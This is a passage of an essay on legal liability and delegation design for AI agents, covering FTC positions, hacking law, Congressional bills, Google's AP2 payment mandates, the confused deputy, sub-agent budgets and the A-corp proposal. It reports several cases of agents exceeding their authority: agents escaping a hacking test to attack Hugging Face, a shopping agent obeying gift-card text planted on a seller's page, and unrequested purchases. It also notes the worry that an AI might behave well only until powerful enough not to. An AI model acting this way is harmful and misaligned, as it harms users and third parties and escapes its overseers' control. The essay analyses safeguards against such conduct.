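Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, does not accept that AI agents are independent actors. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson said in September 2026 that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He thinks that talking about agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability, and that existing product and consumer protection laws should be tried before Congress writes new ones. The commission has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

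Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed penalizing Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The two positions are consistent if the person using a tool should answer for its use. Rytr's customers would have been the ones using its tool to deceive people, whereas OpenAI was using its own models. But Ferguson's comparison describes a tool that does what somebody told it to do. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or told the shopping agent to cancel the theatre's order. Consumer protection law can often avoid this problem by examining how the company tested and supervised its product, which is the company's own conduct.

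Hacking law does not easily assign responsibility for an act that nobody authorized, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish noted in *AI Gone Rogue* (August 2026) that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They suggest using a provision that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless because it reduced its models' safeguards for a hacking test and left them one link to outside software, which they used to get out.

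However, "recklessly" applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional, as it was in the older cases that Cohen and colleagues cite. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him, but he had released a program that was meant to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 case, Porsche deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that caused unintended damage. OpenAI apparently wanted its models to hack only the targets in the exercise, which makes intentional access to other computers hard to show. The seller would face the same difficulty, because victims can sue under the act only if somebody has violated it.

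Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical case outside hacking, in which a trading firm's AI agent has learned from an outdated copy of the US Code. The agent treats *spoofing* (misleading the market by placing orders one intends to cancel) as still legal and does it on a large scale. The crime requires that somebody acted knowingly, but the people at the firm were at worst careless.

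If nobody at the firm knew about the spoofing, a prison sentence would be hard to justify, and the other traders mainly need their money back. A more worrying case is a company that knows its agents may break into other people's systems and runs them anyway. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human being, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is fair for the hacking statute but too broad for liability in general, since negligence doesn't require intent.

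### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Senator Josh Hawley disagreed with the White House and much of his own party at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He wants developers to face product-liability standards, Krishnan reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

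Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's stricter draft bill would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

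Under the first approach, the seller might lose if the developer had trained its model not to use stolen passwords and tested it thoroughly, because the developer could argue that its limits on the model were reasonable. That argument would not help the developer under the second approach, but the seller would still need the law to cover a purely financial loss.

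## Designing delegation: granting, showing, passing on and withdrawing authority

Damages and guarantees help only after something has gone wrong. The user who ordered 40 office chairs could have prevented much of the trouble when she delegated the task. She typed one sentence and had a card on file, which left the sellers, and perhaps later a court, to guess the rest of her agent's authority.

### Eight things to settle in advance

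The earlier disputes show what a better delegation would contain. The rental company in case C had no way to check whether the agent was authorized to commit the user for a year. The permit agent had a card even though its task didn't involve paying for anything. If a user changes her mind on Wednesday, her agent's helpers may keep shopping until Friday.

| Element | For the chairs | Dispute it helps to prevent |
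|---|---|---|
| A named principal | The user, not the service or the developer | Which of them made the purchase |
| A task | Buy office chairs | Whether the agent may also renew a parking permit |
| Limits | 40 new chairs, bought outright, at most £4,000 including tax | Whether second-hand chairs or a rental will do |
| An end date | Friday at noon | Whether an order placed the following week binds her |
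| Proof that others can check | A signed statement that the seller's software can verify | Whether the seller had good reason to trust the agent |
| Rules for passing authority on | Only to helpers from the same service, within the same limits | Whether a program she has never heard of can spend her money |
| A way to withdraw it | A stop button that also reaches the helpers | Whether an order placed after she cancelled is hers |
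| A record | Each order, linked to the permission behind it | Which agent acted, and what she had approved |

A traditional power of attorney, a signed document that lets one person act for another, contains most of this. But it is hard to withdraw, because old copies stay in circulation, and it doesn't record how anyone used it. Software can improve on both, though it handles the task and the limits less well, because a program can easily check a price but not whether a chair is "smart enough for clients".

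An agent that only compares prices doesn't need all eight. They matter once it can spend money, sign something or delete something.

### Tokens and identifiers

Many people still delegate by giving an agent full access to their accounts. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that take control of a browser in which the user has already logged in, or that use cookies (small files that keep her logged in) that she has given them. The website treats such an agent as the user, so it can do anything there that she can.

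An *access token* is narrower. It is a piece of data that a service issues to a program once the user agrees, and it usually includes an expiry time and a *scope*, a list of permitted actions. An email provider could give the permit agent a token for reading and moving messages but not for sending them. The provider checks the token at every request, and the user can cancel it without changing her password. Such a token would not have stopped the £60 renewal, because the agent paid with a card saved in her browser, and a narrow token does little to limit an agent that can also use the browser.

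An ordinary token also gives a website very little information about who sent the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues propose combining three credentials, building on the systems that already let people log in to one site with an account from another. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and describes its properties. The third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the user has authorized this agent to do, and for how long. A website could then check the whole chain, and an investigator could later trace it to a person. South and colleagues also suggest turning ordinary-language instructions into precise permissions that a person can review. This is sensible, but the translation can introduce further misreadings.

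Companies already sell parts of this. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists several current systems for identifying agents, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. An identifier shows only which agent someone is dealing with, just as a passport shows who its holder is but doesn't prove that they may sign for a company.

### From the user's signature to the seller's check

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, goes further because it records what the user agreed to buy. It relies on digital signatures. The signer has a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text since. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, a purchase in the user's absence would go roughly like this:

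1. The agent looks at what is on sale and drafts two *open mandates*. One lists the chair models she would accept, the quantity of 40 and the permitted sellers. The other allows a payment of up to £4,000 from a particular card.
2. A *trusted surface* shows her both drafts. This is a screen that runs on ordinary fixed code, not on a language model, so the agent cannot show her one thing and get her signature on another. She confirms with a fingerprint, say, and the surface signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, which makes them useless to a program that steals them.
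3. She closes her laptop. The agent fills a basket at one of the sellers, and the seller signs a statement of the order: 40 chairs for £3,900.
4. The agent writes two *closed mandates* for exactly that order and signs them with its own key. They contain a *hash* of the seller's statement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the statement.
5. The *credential provider*, for example the digital wallet that holds her card, checks the payment against her limits and issues a payment token.
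6. The seller receives the token and the mandates for the order. Its software checks the signatures, compares the hash with its own statement, and confirms that she allowed these chairs, this quantity and this seller. Then it starts the payment, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

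If the seller's software finds a condition it cannot resolve, it can send the order back for the user to approve in person.

Under this system, an order for £4,300 would fail at step 5. Case B would probably never arise, because the user would see before signing whether the list included second-hand chairs. But the system is less flexible. The user can't ask for "40 office chairs", because the standard condition for goods uses a list of specific items, and the agent can't buy a bargain that appears on Thursday unless the list already includes it.

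Some of her other limits fit AP2 less well. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a condition for the date of payment but none for the date of delivery, so "by Friday" would need an extension. The rental in case C would fail the checks if the seller gave rentals their own product number. If the seller used the same number for rentals and sales, the first £300 payment could pass every check. Later instalments would fail because she never allowed repeated payments, but she might still owe them under the rental agreement.

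Dividing the checks also creates a weakness, because the wallet checks only the amount and the payee, and only the seller compares the goods with her list. Suppose the seller in case E is one she had approved, and it planted the text about gift cards itself. Its software could skip the comparison, and the payment would still pass the wallet's checks because it was under £4,000 and went to a permitted shop. The signed mandates would at least make it easy to prove afterwards that the seller had ignored her list.

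A signature's value as evidence also depends on whose key made it. AP2 allows a variant in which the company that provides the agent signs instead of the user. The seller then has proof that the company vouches for the user's consent, which is useful but weaker than the user's own signature. If the user and the company later disagree about what the user approved, the company's signature can hardly settle the dispute.

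This is still mostly a design and not yet a common way to shop. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group best known for replacing passwords with passkeys. Mastercard contributed a related framework at the same time. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance has set up a working group on how users can delegate actions to AI agents. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, points out that the donation keeps Google at the centre of the field. Shops can now announce in a machine-readable profile that they accept these mandates, as UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains, but in July 2026 Lumar's *AP2* described adoption as still in early pilots.

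### The confused deputy

An agent buying gift cards on a stranger's suggestion is a new version of an old problem. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system folder, where it kept statistics and the company kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with its notes.

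The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler did. The compiler had permission, so it used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and had no way to track which one it was using.

An AI agent is in the same position in case E, where it uses the user's card to follow a stranger's instruction. Training the model to ignore such instructions helps, but the training has to work every time.

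Hardy's remedy was to send the permission with the request. A customer who wants notes written to a file gives the compiler the right to write to that file, and the compiler uses only that right. The customer can't give it a right to the billing records because he doesn't have one. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a separate permission for each task. During the chair order, the agent would have permission to buy chairs but not gift cards. A key limited in this way could not have deleted PocketOS's database.

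Narrow permissions limit the damage a stranger can do, but they don't make the agent harder to manipulate. If the agent is buying a chair, text on a seller's page could still persuade it to choose the worst one it is permitted to buy. An agent with a broad task, such as "manage my inbox", also needs permissions that a stranger could use to do harm.

### What a valid credential leaves open

Under AP2, a seller can verify only that an order meets the conditions the user signed. The documentation promises "verifiable intent", but there are at least two ways a credential can fail to capture what the user intended.

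One is that the conditions may be wrong from the start, because the agent drafts them from its own understanding of her request. AP2 requires it to repeat back what it thinks she wants before she signs, which gives her a chance to notice a mistake. If she misses it, every later check will compare the agent's actions with the wrong conditions.

The other is that an act can meet all the conditions and still defeat their purpose. The order in case D would pass despite the lie about the charity, because the chairs, the seller and the price are all permitted. The hotel agent's booking would pass too, because checking the price against a limit doesn't reveal a cheaper room or a commission. One could add a condition that no comparable room be more than 10% cheaper, but somebody would have to decide which rooms are comparable, which is the judgement she wanted to delegate.

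A credential is therefore good evidence of an agent's authority but poor evidence of its loyalty to the user. It can also omit limits the user has set on that authority. If the user told her agent in the chat not to buy from a particular firm, and the signed list still includes that firm, the seller may rely on the list, but the agent should follow her instruction.

### Passing authority on

AI agents increasingly split their work among other agents. Lawyers start from an old maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate), because the principal chose this agent, perhaps for her skill or honesty, and did not choose her replacement. In modern law the maxim is a default. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent if she has authority to do so, and she is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. That authority is often implied, as when someone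 hires a removal firm and expects it to send its own staff.

A user who picks a shopping service probably gives it permission to run several copies of the same model. She is less likely to have agreed to let it pass her address and card details to another company's agent. A short, clear rule in the delegation, such as "helpers from the same service only", would avoid disputes over what she agreed to.

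Another maxim, *nemo dat quod non habet*, holds that nobody can give what he does not have. An agent with £4,000 to spend cannot authorize a helper to spend £5,000. Hobbes's comparison between owning goods and owning actions makes this seem obvious, but an agent that copies a permission keeps the original, whereas a man who sells his horse no longer has it. If the chair agent gives three sub-agents a copy of its own £4,000 limit, each copy complies with the maxim, but together the sub-agents can spend £12,000 and order 120 chairs.

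So the agent has to divide the limits. Suppose it does so at £100 a chair, and each sub-agent then looks for the best price it can find:

| Sub-agent | Chairs | Budget | Price found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | £2,000 | £1,900 |
| Second | 12 | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Third | 8 | £800 | £840 |
| Total | 40 | £4,000 | £3,940 |

The whole order would fit the user's mandate, but the third sub-agent can't place its part. The lead agent can solve this by moving the spare £100 from the first budget to the third. It should cut the first budget before raising the third. Otherwise the sub-agents would briefly have £4,100 to spend between them, and software is fast enough that they could spend it all in that time.

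A shared budget avoids the need to move money between sub-agents, but two of them can end up spending the same money. Suppose the first sub-agent has spent £1,900, leaving £2,100. The second finds chairs for £1,200 and the third finds some for £1,000. Each checks the balance before the other has bought anything, sees that its order fits, and buys. The total is £4,100, which is £100 over budget. To prevent this, whoever keeps the balance has to reserve the money for one order before answering the next request.

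AP2 has a condition for a total budget, so somebody must keep a running total of payments. The wallet is the natural choice, because each seller sees only its own order. The documentation expresses the maximum for a single payment in pence but its example budget in whole units of currency, so a careless programmer could turn £4,000 into £400,000. The protocol does not yet cover delegation from one agent to another. It also cannot spread one signed list of goods over several orders, so for three sellers the user would have to sign three lists, for 20, 12 and 8 chairs.

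Withdrawal has to follow the same path as the grant. If the user cancels on Wednesday and the lead agent stops, but the third sub-agent holds a token valid until Friday, that token still works unless someone tells the shops. One solution is for each shop to check with the issuer before every sale that the token is still valid. Another is to make tokens expire quickly, which limits how long a cancelled one can be used. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish, and the mandates in its example last an hour.

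A user who cancels an agent's authority in her app may still be legally bound by its later orders. Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, so a seller who reasonably believes the agent still acts for the user can hold her to the order. A token that fails when the seller checks it would remove that belief, which is a good practical reason to use one.

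### One agent for a whole team

Five colleagues may share one agent that books rooms, buys supplies and answers questions about their files. Hobbes writes in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* that the members of a crowd with one representative remain "many authors". Each member gives the representative authority "from himself in particular" and, if he sets limits, owns only the acts he commissioned.

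This fits the shared agent well. If Amina lets it spend £4,000 on chairs and Joel lets it read his calendar, the chairs are Amina's purchase and not Joel's. The agent must therefore keep each person's permissions separate. Otherwise an intern could ask it for the team's salaries, and it would fetch them with the director's access, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, with colleagues in place of customers. For each request, the agent should use only the permissions of the person asking, plus whatever the others have agreed to share.

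Hobbes is less helpful when two authors disagree. His rule that the majority speaks for all applies where the representative is a group, such as an assembly. Here the representative is one program, and the people it serves disagree. If Amina wants grey chairs and Joel wants blue ones, counting votes would be odd when the budget is Amina's. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises the reverse problem of what the chain of command is when several agents of one organization act in conflict.

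His remarks on voting are more useful for teams that require joint approval. He warns that a body in which every member has a veto often becomes "a mute person", unable to act when it matters most. When a vote on whether to act now or later is tied, he reasons that failing to decide to act amounts to deciding to wait. Waiting is also a sound default for an agent. If two managers must both approve an order for chairs and one refuses, the agent should not place the order.

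### Which AI did it

All of this assumes that one can tell the agents apart. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a family whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. The connection improves, but three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Every company involved insists that its system stayed within its instructions, and the small agents no longer exist.

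Counting hardware or models doesn't show how many AI actors there were. A single conversation may run on chips in several countries, copies of one model can have different instructions, and models from different companies can pursue the same plan. An agent may also change piece by piece, with a new model one month and new memories the next, until nothing of the original is left.

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. *Thin* identity links each act to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity sorts AI systems into units with stable goals, so that the law can influence them directly. They illustrate the second with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each is happy as long as one of them succeeds, only punishing both will work. In their view, the law has to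 find out which AI systems fit the first case and which fit the second, with no way to look inside them.

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that identifiable people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold the master key and issue limited tokens to other agents. For example, one token could let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, and another could let an agent spend up to $100. A public registry would let outsiders check each token's limits. After an incident, an investigator could trace the token back through the chain of delegation to the company and its owners.

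The A-corp proposal relies on financial incentives to establish thick identity. AI systems need computing power and other resources for almost any goal, so a manager will be careful to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will go bankrupt. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents and avoid lawsuits because lawsuits are expensive, so nobody would need to settle how many AI systems each one contained.

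The first half of this is convincing. A chain of limited, signed tokens shows who sent an agent without relying on philosophical argument. It also doesn't require a new kind of company, since the user could issue the first token herself.

The second half depends on agents having long-term goals. A chair agent whose only goal is 40 chairs by Friday loses nothing if its A-corp goes bankrupt in March. Bankruptcy also removes bad managers only after they have done the damage. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents acted almost as one unit, but at least one refused to join. A company made up of such agents might behave coherently most of the time, but relying on that would be risky.

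Arbel and colleagues also want every act under a valid token to count as the A-corp's, with no defence that a sub-agent exceeded its authority. Sellers would welcome the certainty, but the rule would remove the distinction between what an agent can do and what it may do, which protects the user in case C. Her only protection would be the token's limits, which can't express everything she meant. The A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had put in, so if an A-corp worth £500 had cancelled the theatre's order, the seller would be £700 short of his £1,200. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already hold the owners of companies with too little money liable, and they are open to stricter rules if experience shows a need for them.

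They respond to several objections. One is that they treat software as a person with wishes and fears. They reply that they need only predictable behaviour, which seems fair. A harder objection is that an AI system might behave well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. They answer that an A-corp's wealth is visible and that courts can confiscate it. That works as long as the wealth stays within the courts' reach, but a system planning to break the rules would presumably think of moving it first. They also point to taxes and regulation as ways to keep A-corps from owning much of the economy, but voters would have to keep both strong enough as the A-corps grew richer.

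### Approval fatigue and privacy

Strict limits make an agent ask the user more questions, and people get tired of answering them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention. But someone who has just approved thirty requests in a row is likely to approve the next one a little faster. The people in Yan's experiment were more selective, but they had only one simulated day to supervise.

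Older research on phones and browsers supports the same conclusion. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app. Just 3% of the people in their online survey could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt measured how people reacted to real browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of the warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that people do read some warnings and that design has a considerable effect on whether they do.

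Asking the user about everything is a poor way to protect her. With AP2's open mandate, she gives approval once, before the shopping starts, instead of at every step. That seems better if she reads the mandate. If she doesn't, she may be worse off than with no system at all, because a signed mandate gives the seller strong evidence that she approved every line, while a careless click in an ordinary app leaves room to argue about what she meant. A short list in plain words, with anything unusual at the top, would help her more than a complete one. A request to commit her for 12 months should have its own screen, but the agent needn't ask her to choose between two kinds of packing tape.

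A delegation that names the principal, proves the task and records each step also reduces privacy, because it describes a person's life in some detail. AP2 limits this by splitting the information. The seller sees which goods the user allowed, while the user's price limit goes to the wallet and the payment companies. Hiding the limit from the seller can also help the user get a lower price, because a seller who knows that a buyer would pay £4,000 for a set of chairs has little reason to offer them for £3,900. The split is less effective when one company plays several roles, which the specification permits.

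Leaving her name off the credential would not be enough to keep her anonymous. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli, Singh and colleagues (2015) studied three months of card records for 1.1 million people, with the names removed, and found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. An agent that shows every shop the same permanent number would create similar records. Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a payment card, since the seller sees that it is valid and the bank knows whose it is. But they also want a public register of owners, which would let anyone with the number look up the person behind it. A better arrangement would give the agent a different number for each shop and let only the issuer connect them, under a court order if necessary. The seller of the chairs could still check that somebody had authorized the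 purchase, and could find out who if she failed to pay.
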